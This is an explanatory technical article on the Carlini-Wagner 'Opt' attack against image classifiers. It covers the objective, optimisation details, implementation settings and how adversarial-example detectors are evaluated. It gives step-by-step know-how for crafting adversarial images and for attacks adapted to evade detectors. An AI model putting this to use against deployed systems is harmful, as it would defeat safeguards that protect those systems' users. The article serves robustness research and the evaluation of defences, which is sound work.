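# The Opt Attack on Neural Network Classifiers and Its Use as a Baseline for Detectors

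## The attack, its names and the terms needed to follow it

The Opt attack is a method for making a neural network mislabel an image. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and uses numerical optimisation to search for a second image that is as close as possible to the first but gets a wrong label. The two images usually look the same to a person. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the method to break defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack succeeded on every image they tried. They also proposed it as a baseline, meaning that designers should at least check that a new defence resists this attack before anyone trusts that defence.

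The attack appears often in papers on detection, usually as a column in a table. A detector is a test that labels each input as natural or adversarial, and people who propose one have to show which attacks it catches. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) included a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, and later papers have continued to use it. *FeatureLens* (2025) includes it among four representative attacks, *AdvScan* (2026) includes it among three common ones, and *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) lists it as a row in a table.

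### From pixels to a label

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A 28-by-28 greyscale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, comes to 784 of them, each between 0 and 1. A 32-by-32 colour picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, comes to 3,072. The network passes these numbers through its layers and ends up with one score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an input x, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A last step, the softmax function, turns them into probabilities F(x) that add up to one:

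F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The class with the highest probability becomes the label. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and the logits alone are enough to determine the label. Some detection papers call logits "pre-softmax outputs".

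### Adversarial examples and distance

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives it a wrong label. The attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, such as making a 3 be classified as an 8, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as just a quicker and often less accurate way of attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

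The literature mostly uses three distances to measure how much an attack changes an image. L0 is the number of pixels changed. L2 is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. A change can be small by one distance and large by another. Turning one pixel of an MNIST digit from black to white gives a value of 1 for all three, while brightening all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 1.4 and an L∞ of 0.05. Carlini and Wagner built a version of their attack for each distance and did not claim that any of the three matches human perception exactly. The distance is usually called distortion, which for the Opt attack normally means L2.

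A distortion figure also depends on how the attacker chose the target class. With the kind of objective that Carlini and Wagner settled on, the mean L2 distortion on MNIST was 1.94 when the target was the easiest wrong class, 3.47 when it was a random wrong class and 6.03 when it was the hardest. If two papers report different distortions for this attack, they may have used different rules for choosing the target.

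The attack needs white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient, which shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower a chosen output. The optimiser follows this gradient step by step. Few real attackers would have this much access, but the US standards agency NIST (2025) considers white-box attacks worth studying because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face. White-box attacks also matter in practice, according to Carlini and Wagner, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute for it, attack the substitute with full access, and use the resulting images against the original.

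### Where the name "Opt" comes from

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) shortened "optimization-based attack" to "Opt" in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They studied whether local intrinsic dimensionality, an estimate of how many dimensions the data around a point appear to fill, can be used to detect adversarial examples. For the attack, they cited the paper by Carlini and Wagner and *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016).

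The two papers cited for Opt describe different algorithms. Liu and colleagues minimise a loss that uses class probabilities, whereas Carlini and Wagner's loss uses logits, the network's outputs before softmax. Liu and colleagues also set the weight on distance to zero in all their optimisation experiments, because a search that starts at the original image tends to find an adversarial image nearby anyway. Ma and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's own code. They describe Opt as using only the logits to guide the change, and the formula on their conference slides is Carlini and Wagner's, including the squared L2 distance. An "Opt" column in their tables therefore refers to the L2 form of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

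Most other authors write "C&W" or "CW". Neither label specifies the norm, so a reader comparing tables can be misled. The "C&W" column of Feinman and colleagues, for example, holds results for the L0 version, so its figures are not comparable with those in an L2 Opt column. The name "Opt" can also refer to a different attack. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) uses "Opt-attack" for a method that receives only the predicted label from the network, and NIST lists that method as the "OPT attack". A table with a column of query counts probably refers to Cheng's attack.

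### The attacks that share a table with Opt

Ma and colleagues tested their detector on Opt and four other attacks that are older or simpler. The experiments in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) still use a similar set, consisting of FGSM, BIM, JSMA and CW.

FGM, the fast gradient method, computes the gradient once and takes a single step, moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount, whichever way increases the classifier's error. Strictly, this is the fast gradient *sign* method, FGSM. Liu and colleagues distinguish the two, but the formula for FGM on Ma and colleagues' slides includes the sign.

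BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats that step many times at a smaller size. Feinman and colleagues ran it in two ways. BIM-a stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, which leaves the image just across the boundary between two classes. BIM-b runs for a fixed number of steps (50 in Ma and colleagues' experiments), which moves the image well beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues measured a mean L2 distortion of 0.48 for BIM-a and 2.14 for BIM-b.

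The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a large amount. In each round, it ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, then alters the best pair. It repeats this until the predicted label changes.

Newer tables often add PGD, projected gradient descent, which also takes many steps and moves the image back within a fixed distance limit after each one. Unlike FGM, BIM and PGD, Opt has no such limit in its standard form. It minimises distance as part of its objective, so it keeps searching for an image closer to the original after finding one that fools the classifier. This takes far more computation than a single gradient step.

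### What a detector reports

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. For example, one of Feinman and colleagues' detectors scores an image by its distance from the training images of its predicted class in the network's last hidden layer.

Adversarial inputs count as the positives, so the true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake. Authors differ on which inputs count as harmless. Feinman and colleagues, and later Ma and colleagues, mix ordinary images with noisy ones, whose random disturbance is the same size as the adversarial change. A detector that reacts to any disturbance will do badly on that mix. *FeatureLens* uses only normal images for the harmless half, with 3,000 normal and 3,000 adversarial images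 for each attack.

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that a detector with an accuracy of 60% can be very useful or entirely useless. Suppose two detectors are tested on 100 adversarial images and 100 natural ones. Detector A flags 20 of the adversarial images and none of the natural ones, while detector B flags all 100 adversarial images and 80 of the natural ones. Both label 120 of the 200 images correctly, which is an accuracy of 60%. In a working system, A would stop a fifth of the attacks without rejecting any natural images, but B would reject four in five natural images.

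Accuracy also depends on the proportion of inputs that are adversarial. If only 10 inputs in 1,000 are adversarial and both detectors keep their true and false positive rates, A's accuracy rises to 99.2% and B's falls to 20.8%. A detector that never flags anything would be 99% accurate. Precision, which *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) defines as the fraction of flagged samples that are truly adversarial, also depends on this proportion. B's precision drops from 56% to a little over 1%.

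The usual remedy is to report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one. If two adversarial images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two natural ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%. A figure far below 50% means that the score separates the two groups, but natural inputs tend to score higher than adversarial ones.

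AUC is convenient for comparing papers because it does not depend on the mix of inputs or on any one threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their own detector on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with a Carlini-Wagner-style L2 attack that took the detector into account. The AUC was 71.5%, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean images, the detector caught only 1.6% of the adversarial ones. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, it caught 2.4%, so it flagged clean images about twice as often as adversarial ones. Most adversarial images scored higher than a typical clean image, yet almost none scored higher than the most suspicious few percent of clean images, which is where a usable threshold has to be. Carlini and Wagner recommended in 2017 that authors report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive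 rate. Some now do, and *NeuroTrace* (2026) includes that figure next to the AUC because security work needs few false alarms.

### Oblivious and adaptive tests

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew. In an oblivious test, the attacker targets only the classifier, and the detector then tries to identify the resulting images. In an adaptive test, the attacker also knows the detector and searches for an image that fools both. In their 2017 paper, Carlini and Wagner call the first attacker zero-knowledge and the second perfect-knowledge. They add an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the detector's type and training method but does not have the trained detector. This attacker builds a substitute detector, hoping that images which get past it will also get past the real one.

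Papers use "white-box" and "oblivious" in different senses. The Opt attack is white-box with respect to the classifier, so in an ordinary oblivious test with Opt, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the detector's decision rule. When Feinman and colleagues call their method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", they mean that the detector does not know the attack, rather than that the attacker does not know the detector.

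Many detectors are trained on examples of the same attacks used to test them. Feinman and colleagues trained their combined detector on adversarial images from each of the attacks in their test, and Ma and colleagues, in their main comparison, trained and tested on the same attack. A high score under those conditions does not show that the detector would recognise an attack absent from its training data. *NeuroTrace* includes this caveat about its own results, many of them close to perfect, because its training set contained samples from every attack in the evaluation.

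An oblivious test is easier for a detector to pass than an adaptive one. A detector that fails the oblivious test will also fail an adaptive test, because an attacker who knows about the detector can still use an attack that ignores it. Passing the oblivious test doesn't show that the detector would pass an adaptive one, since the attacker never tried to evade it. For this reason, *GraphRectify* (2026) calls for attacks that take the defence into account, as does NIST's guidance on defences in general.

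## The objective and how it is minimised

The Opt attack refines a method that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They treated the search for such an example as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a target label l, find the change r that solves:

minimise ‖r‖₂
subject to: the network labels x + r as l, and every pixel of x + r lies in [0, 1]

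Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm of the change, so the solution x + r is the closest valid image to x that the network labels l. If the network already labels x as l, the solution is x itself, so l must be a different label.

### From a condition to a penalty

The condition on the label makes this problem hard because the label changes abruptly. At almost every point, a tiny change to the pixels leaves the label the same, so the gradient is zero and an optimiser has no direction to follow.

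Szegedy and colleagues therefore dropped the condition and added a penalty in its place. They minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

with the pixels still confined to [0, 1]. The loss is a smooth measure of how far the network is from predicting l. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to l. The constant c sets the weight of distance against loss. To find the minimum they used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates how a function curves from its successive gradients, in a variant that accepts limits on each variable. They repeated this for different values of c.

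If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), this procedure would find the exact solution. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so Szegedy and colleagues got an approximation, but it still produced a very close adversarial example for every image and network they tried. Their distortion figures are not directly comparable with later ones, because they averaged the squared change over the pixels before taking the square root. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the L2 distance is 28 times their figure, so the 0.058 they reported for one small network corresponds to about 1.6.

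Carlini and Wagner kept the idea of a penalty and changed what goes into it. Their first step was to replace the condition on the label with a condition on a number. Suppose a function f is at most 0 exactly when the target class wins. Then the original problem is the same as

minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² subject to f(x′) ≤ 0 and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

where x′ is the changed image and n is the number of pixel values. (Squaring the distance makes it easier to differentiate and does not alter which image is closest.) The second step was to move f into the quantity being minimised:

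minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c·f(x′) subject to x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

For a suitable c, this problem has the same optimal solution as the previous one. Many functions could serve as f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven and chose one that uses the logits.

Szegedy and colleagues multiply the distance by a constant c, so a larger c gives an image closer to the original. Carlini and Wagner apply c to the misclassification term instead, so a larger c gives more weight to reaching the wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they search for the minimum c that produces the target label, which is confusing because, with c on the distance term, the closest image should come from the largest c that still produces that label. Carlini and Wagner describe the older search as one for the c that gives the smallest distance.

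### The full objective

For a target class t, the function that Carlini and Wagner chose is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ₜ is the logit of the target class for the changed image, and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. The logit margin is this maximum minus the target's logit. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the target is the second class, the margin is 5 − 3 = 2, and the classifier predicts the first class. If a change to the image moves the logits to 3.5, 4 and 1, the margin is −0.5, and the classifier predicts the target. Of the other classes, only the one with the highest logit affects the margin at any moment, although which class that is may change as the image changes.

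The outer maximum sets a lower bound on f, which is 0 when κ = 0. In that case, while another class scores higher than the target, f equals the margin, and its gradient shows how to change the pixels to reduce the margin. Once the target's score matches or exceeds every other score, f and its gradient are both zero, so only the distance term is active, and it pulls the image back towards the original. If the image crosses back over the boundary, the margin becomes positive and the gradient of f again moves the image towards the target class. The search therefore settles close to the boundary between the two classes. Without the lower bound, the objective would keep falling as the target's lead grew, and the optimiser would increase the distance to gain an unnecessarily large lead.

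The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit before f stops falling. With κ = 2, the target must lead by 2 logits. Under softmax, a class that leads another by κ logits is exp(κ) times as probable, so a lead of 2 makes the target about 7.4 times as probable as the next most probable class, and a lead of 40 makes it more than 10¹⁷ times as probable. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main attacks and values up to 40 when they wanted images made for one network to fool another.

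Most other users leave κ at 0 too, according to *DASH* (2025), which combines several existing attacks into one. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that with κ = 0, any slight further change to the image may undo the misclassification. Some tests of detectors raise κ partly for this reason.

Software often uses a slightly different formula. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a library of attacks and defences, has max(margin + κ, 0) where Carlini and Wagner's paper has max(margin, −κ). The first always exceeds the second by the constant κ, so the same image minimises both.

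For the untargeted attack, y stands for the original label and the function becomes

f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ᵧ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} , −κ )

This is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and it becomes negative when another class scores higher. *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper on another attack library, gives both the targeted and untargeted forms and uses the untargeted one in its main formula. A user who wants the targeted attack from Carlini and Wagner's experiments has to select it explicitly.

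### A two-pixel example

A small example shows how c and κ work. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a network has two classes, A and B, with logits Z_A = 5x₁ and Z_B = 5x₂. The original image is (0.7, 0.5). Its logits are 3.5 and 2.5, so the network labels it A. The attack's target class is B.

The margin is 5x₁ − 5x₂, which starts at 1. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second reduce it equally fast, so the shortest route to the boundary changes both by the same amount t, giving the image (0.7 − t, 0.5 + t). The squared distance is then 2t², the margin is 1 − 10t, and the objective is

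2t² + c·max(1 − 10t, −κ)

When κ = 0 and the image has not reached the boundary, increasing t raises the distance term at a rate of 4t and lowers the other term at a rate of 10c. These rates are equal at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.02, the minimum is at t = 0.05, which gives the image (0.65, 0.55), and the network still labels it A. The attack has failed, although the optimiser has found the true minimum of its objective. The boundary is at t = 0.1, so c must rise to 0.04 for the minimum to reach it.

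For any c of 0.04 or more, the minimum is at t = 0.1. The image there is (0.6, 0.6), at an L2 distance of 0.141 from the original. Raising c to 1 or 100 does not move the minimum, because f is flat beyond t = 0.1 and a larger t would only add distance.

Both logits are tied at 3 at (0.6, 0.6), so an actual attack has to end slightly beyond that point. In *l0_attack.py*, his code for the L0 version, Carlini (2016) adds 0.01 to the margin, so the penalty disappears only once the target class's logit is higher by that amount.

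When κ = 2, the function f becomes flat at t = 0.3, where 1 − 10t = −2. The balance point reaches t = 0.3 when c = 0.12. The attack then ends at (0.4, 0.8), where the logits are 2 and 4 and the network gives B a probability of 88%. The distance is 0.424, three times the earlier distance. Values of c between 0.04 and 0.12 produce intermediate images. At c = 0.08, for instance, the image is (0.5, 0.7), which the network labels B with a logit lead of only 1.

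| κ | Smallest c that works | Final image | Logits of A and B | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | (0.6, 0.6) | 3 and 3 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.12 | (0.4, 0.8) | 2 and 4 | 0.424 |

These values depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying both logits by 10 would leave every label unchanged, but c would then need to be only 0.004 for κ = 0. The attack would also reach a lead of 2 at a distance of 0.170 instead of 0.424. The same κ can therefore be hard to reach on one network and trivial on another, and no single value of c suits all networks.

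### Keeping the pixels valid

The objective still comes with the condition that every pixel lies between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of enforcing it.

The most obvious way to keep every pixel between 0 and 1 is to clip the image after each step, setting any pixel above 1 to 1 and any below 0 to 0. This is called projected gradient descent. It can work badly with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image in a way that the optimiser's running averages do not account for.

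Another way is to leave the optimiser's variables unbounded and clip only the copy that goes into f. This does not alter the optimiser's steps, but it creates flat regions in the objective. If a variable has drifted to 1.3, the network receives a pixel value of 1, and would still receive 1 if the variable moved to 1.29 or 1.31. The gradient for that pixel is therefore zero, even though a darker pixel might be better, and the variable can get stuck.

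The method they adopted replaces each pixel with a function of a new variable w:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly and stays between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. The image is therefore valid whatever value of w the optimiser chooses. In the two-pixel example, the original image (0.7, 0.5) corresponds to w = (0.42, 0), and the attack moves w to (0.20, 0.20). Carlini and Wagner describe the substitution as a smoothed form of clipping that has no completely flat regions.

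With the substitution in place, the L2 attack becomes a search over w with no side conditions at all:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1))

Under this substitution, a pixel of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w, and images such as MNIST digits contain many pure black pixels. Programs avoid the problem by shrinking the pixel values very slightly before converting them. In the L2 code that Carlini published as *l2_attack.py* (2016), a pure white pixel starts at about w = 7.6. The curve is nearly flat there, so lowering w by 1 darkens the pixel by less than two millionths. The pixel can still change because the gradient isn't zero.

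Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping pixels valid in an untargeted test on 1,000 random instances. With the logit margin as f, mean distortion was 1.11 for tanh, 1.16 for clipping inside f and 1.27 for projection, and all three succeeded every time. With a smoothed version of the same function, tanh and projection were nearly equal, at 1.13 and 1.14. They concluded that for the best choices of f, the way of keeping pixels valid matters less than f itself. The case for tanh is mostly convenience, because it works with any optimiser and avoids a known way of getting stuck.

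### Running the search

For a given c, the attack starts with w set to the original image and improves w step by step. Carlini and Wagner tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of each variable's gradient and uses them to set that variable's step size. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam found them nearly ten times faster. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* instead uses gradient descent and searches for a good step size at each iteration.

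An outer loop around this search chooses c. With c = 0, the image never moves. In the two-pixel example, every c above the threshold has the same minimum, and for the logit margin, the best solution remains correct as c grows without limit. When c is very large, however, the search may not reach that solution, because its first steps go wherever f falls fastest and practically ignore distance. On a real network, this can lead the search to a part of the boundary far from the closest point. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is often the best choice, because both terms then influence the search from the start.

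They checked this by running the attack with a wide range of c values. They used a probability-based function, so the particular values do not carry over to the logit version. The attack rarely succeeded below c = 1, the distortion hardly changed between 1 and 100, and the results got worse above 100. The smallest successful c gave a distortion within 5% of the best found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Choosing the smallest successful c is therefore a good rule, though a different c would give a noticeably closer result for a few images.

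Carlini's L2 code searches for the smallest c that works by starting at 0.001 and multiplying c by 10 after each failure. After the first success, it repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. The search stops after a set number of tries, nine by default.

In the two-pixel example with κ = 0, the code would try c = 0.001 and 0.01, which fail, and then 0.1, which works. Its next six values would be 0.055, 0.0325, 0.0438, 0.0381, 0.0409 and 0.0395, alternating between success and failure. After these nine tries, the threshold would be known to lie between 0.0395 and 0.0409. Every successful value produces the same image here, but on a real network each value of c can produce a different one.

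The code resets the optimiser and starts again from the original image for each new c. It checks the image after every step and keeps the closest one so far that has the full lead of κ. The image it returns may therefore come from the middle of a run and from any value of c. With κ = 2, the image (0.5, 0.7) from the example would count as a failure even though the network mislabels it.

None of this guarantees finding the closest adversarial image, because the search can get stuck in a local minimum. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner drew random starting points from a ball around the original image, with a radius equal to the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far, and ran the search from each. This reduced the distortion by 12% on average. The default L2 code has no such restarts, so it may produce slightly larger distortions than the full procedure.

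Even with restarts, the distance that the attack reports is an upper limit on the true minimum. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines several attacks of this kind, makes the same point about all of them. If the Opt attack finds a wrong label at a distance of 0.5, the network is vulnerable at that distance, but a closer adversarial image may still exist.

The optimiser treats each pixel as a continuous number, but an ordinary image file stores it as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round each pixel as the last step. Rounding rarely matters for attacks that make large changes, but the changes made by their attack are so small that rounding can undo them.

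In the two-pixel example, suppose the optimiser stops at (0.5995, 0.6005), where B leads by 0.005. On the scale from 0 to 255, both pixels round to 153, and the lead disappears. Lowering the first pixel by one level, to 152, restores it. Carlini and Wagner suggest repairing images spoiled by rounding in this way, changing one pixel value at a time until the attack works again. They counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding.

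### Settings in the paper and in common software

In the runs that compared objectives and ways of keeping pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each attack and ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each value, a total of 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target. Few users run the attack for that long. Carlini's (2016) sample script, *test_attack.py*, cuts the iterations to 1,000, and *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*, from the security library of the deep-learning framework MindSpore, also tries fewer values of c.

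| Settings | Values of c | Iterations for each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, comparison runs | 20 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Carlini, defaults of the L2 code | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Carlini, sample script | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| MindSpore, defaults | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Running fewer iterations usually makes little difference on an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 iterations, and found that in 92% of cases Adam came within 95% of the optimum in the first 1,000. But the remaining 8% might include the images that matter most in a test of a defence, and a defence can also slow the search's convergence.

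Skipping the search for c is riskier. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to speed up the attack, and *Torchattacks* treats c as a number for the user to set. In the two-pixel example, a fixed c of 0.03 fails every time, however many iterations the optimiser runs. Results from that setting would make the network appear to resist the Opt attack, even though an image at a distance of 0.141 defeats it. If the fixed c is too high, the attack succeeds but may return an image further away than necessary.

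Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, considers the attack's number of iterations impractical for adversarial training, in which a network continually learns from fresh adversarial examples. The time matters less for a one-off test. Carlini and Wagner report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes on any image, and that their L2 code can attack hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor.

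In *nn robust attacks*, the page that accompanies the code, Carlini (2016) says that every setting trades strength for speed in a predictable direction. The effects of coding errors are harder to predict, and *AttackBench* (2024), which compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks in over 800 configurations, uncovered faults that kept many of them from finding better solutions, or from running at all. A paper that reports only "C&W, κ = 0" omits the number of values of c, the number of iterations, the step size and the implementation, all of which strongly affect how thoroughly the attack searches.

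### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L2 attack is also a component of the L0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible. The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient, and Carlini and Wagner eliminate pixels instead. They first run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change. They then multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of f at that pixel, which estimates how much the change contributed to the misclassification. They reset the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, freeze it there, and run the L2 attack again on the rest. They repeat this until the attack fails, then return the last image that worked. The simpler rule of choosing the pixel with the smallest change, without considering the gradient, resulted in 1.5 times as many changed pixels. To save time, each run starts from the previous solution,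 and Carlini's code can also freeze several pixels in a round.

The L∞ version limits the largest change to any pixel. Putting that largest change directly into the objective works poorly, because the penalty then applies to only one pixel at a time. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the optimiser shrinks the first and is free to enlarge the second, and at the next step their roles may swap. The search can go back and forth like this without getting anywhere. Carlini and Wagner instead choose a threshold τ and penalise every pixel by the amount its change exceeds τ:

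minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

where δᵢ is the change to pixel i. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with all changes below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and search again from that solution, and they stop when it can no longer keep every change below the threshold. Both this version and the L0 version start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.

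The L∞ attack that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists under Carlini and Wagner's names differs from their original algorithm. The user sets a maximum change ε, and a rescaled tanh keeps every pixel within ε of its original value while the optimiser minimises f alone. This version searches for any adversarial image within a fixed limit, whereas the original shrinks a threshold to search for the smallest limit at which one exists.

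## Why the attack works on pre-softmax outputs

At each step, the Opt attack runs the current image through the network and uses only the logits. As long as the logit margin is above −κ, the gradient of f is

∇f(x′) = ∇Z(x′)ᵢ − ∇Z(x′)ₜ

where i is the class with the highest logit apart from the target t. The objective contains only the network's last outputs, but computing this gradient takes a backward pass through every layer, which is why the attack needs white-box access.

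The objective depends only on the logits and the distance to the original image. Two images with the same logits and the same distortion score equally well, even if one produces ordinary activations in the hidden layers and the other produces very unusual ones. The objective also does not include the distance to the training images or the output of any detector. A detector that uses hidden layers or neighbouring data therefore measures something the attack does not control.

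Since softmax preserves the order of the scores, an attacker could equivalently require the target class to have the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner tried this, but it often failed.

### Seven objectives compared

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven candidates for f on 1,000 random MNIST instances, using each of the three ways of keeping pixels valid. The table gives the results for the tanh substitution, with three figures in each cell for the easiest wrong class, a random wrong class and the hardest wrong class.

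| Objective | What the attack minimises | Success rate | Mean L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Cross-entropy, shifted by a constant | 100%, 100%, 100% | 2.46, 4.35, 7.76 |
| f₂ | Highest other probability minus Fₜ, with a floor at 0 | 80%, 44%, 18% | 4.55, 3.22, 2.93 |
| f₃ | A smoothed version of f₂ | 77%, 44%, 17% | 4.54, 3.47, 3.09 |
| f₄ | 0.5 minus Fₜ, with a floor at 0 | 86%, 55%, 24% | 5.01, 4.03, 3.55 |
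| f₅ | Minus the logarithm of Fₜ, shifted by a constant | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.97, 3.58, 6.42 |
| f₆ | Highest other logit minus Zₜ, with a floor at 0 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.94, 3.47, 6.03 |
| f₇ | A smoothed version of f₆ | 100%, 100%, 100% | 1.96, 3.53, 6.20 |

The attack uses f₆, with κ added. The function f₂ has the same formula as f₆ but uses probabilities instead of logits, and an attack that uses f₂ fails more than 80% of the time with the hardest target.

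The distortion figures for f₂, f₃ and f₄ cover only the successful attempts, which makes these functions look better than they are. For f₂, the mean falls as the target gets harder, because the attack still succeeds only on instances with an unusually close solution. With a random target, its mean of 3.22 is lower than the 3.47 of f₆, but f₆ also succeeded on the 56% of instances where f₂ failed. Projection raised the success rate of f₂ with the hardest target to 53%, at a mean distortion of 18.90. That is a large change, since two MNIST images can be at most 28 apart.

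In the tanh results, cross-entropy, f₁, succeeded every time, with distortions 25% to 29% above those of f₆, while f₂, f₃ and f₄ often failed to find an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner describe cross-entropy as the worst performer, but in these results that is true only of the mean distortion for random and hardest targets, and only if failures are excluded.

The objective f₅ uses a probability, yet its distortions are within 7% of those of f₆ and it never failed. Taking the logarithm was enough to remove most of the disadvantage of using a probability.

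Two of the formulas appear to contain misprints. The paper gives f₅ as −log(2Fₜ − 2), but Fₜ is a probability and never exceeds 1, so the logarithm is of zero or a negative number. Carlini and Wagner probably meant −log(2Fₜ), which reaches zero when the target's probability reaches one half. The paper also gives f₁ as minus the cross-entropy plus 1, and minimising that would make the target less likely. If the sign of the cross-entropy is reversed and f₅ is −log(2Fₜ), the two functions differ only by a constant and have the same gradient, so they should have performed equally well. The code for f₁ presumably computed something different, or computed the same thing less accurately.

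### Why c needs a steady gradient

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to the constant c, which stays fixed while the optimiser runs. A single value of c can balance f against distance throughout a run only if the gradient of f stays roughly the same size. In their 2017 paper on detectors, they put the best c at about one divided by the size of that gradient.

On the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, the target class's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from the original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, almost flat at the start, steep near the boundary and flat again once the target is well ahead of the other classes.

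With only two classes and a logit margin of m, the target's probability is 1/(1 + exp(m)). The table shows how much each objective changes per unit of margin, ignoring signs and assuming κ is above 5.

| Logit margin | Probability of the target | Cross-entropy for the target | Cross-entropy for the correct label | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0000008 | 1.00 | 0.0000008 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.99 | 0.0067 | 1 |
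| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.99 | 1 |

It is not unusual for the network to classify an image with a lead of 14 logits, and the target's probability is then about 300,000 times less sensitive to the logits than at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner measured a similar range on real networks, where the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ (one millionth) around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

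Suppose c is 1 and the gradient of f is 2⁻²⁰. The gradient of the squared distance is twice the distance moved, so the two gradients cancel after a move of about half a millionth, and the image barely changes. To move the image further, c has to be around a million. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, its average value for f₄ was 10⁶. But as the image approaches the boundary, the gradient of f grows by a factor of about half a million while c stays the same, so the distance term then has little effect.

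The logit margin largely avoids this problem. Its gradient still varies because real networks are not linear, but according to Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper, it usually varies by only one order of magnitude, compared with several for probabilities. When they wrote new losses to evade particular detectors, they often chose ones whose gradients also stay steady in size.

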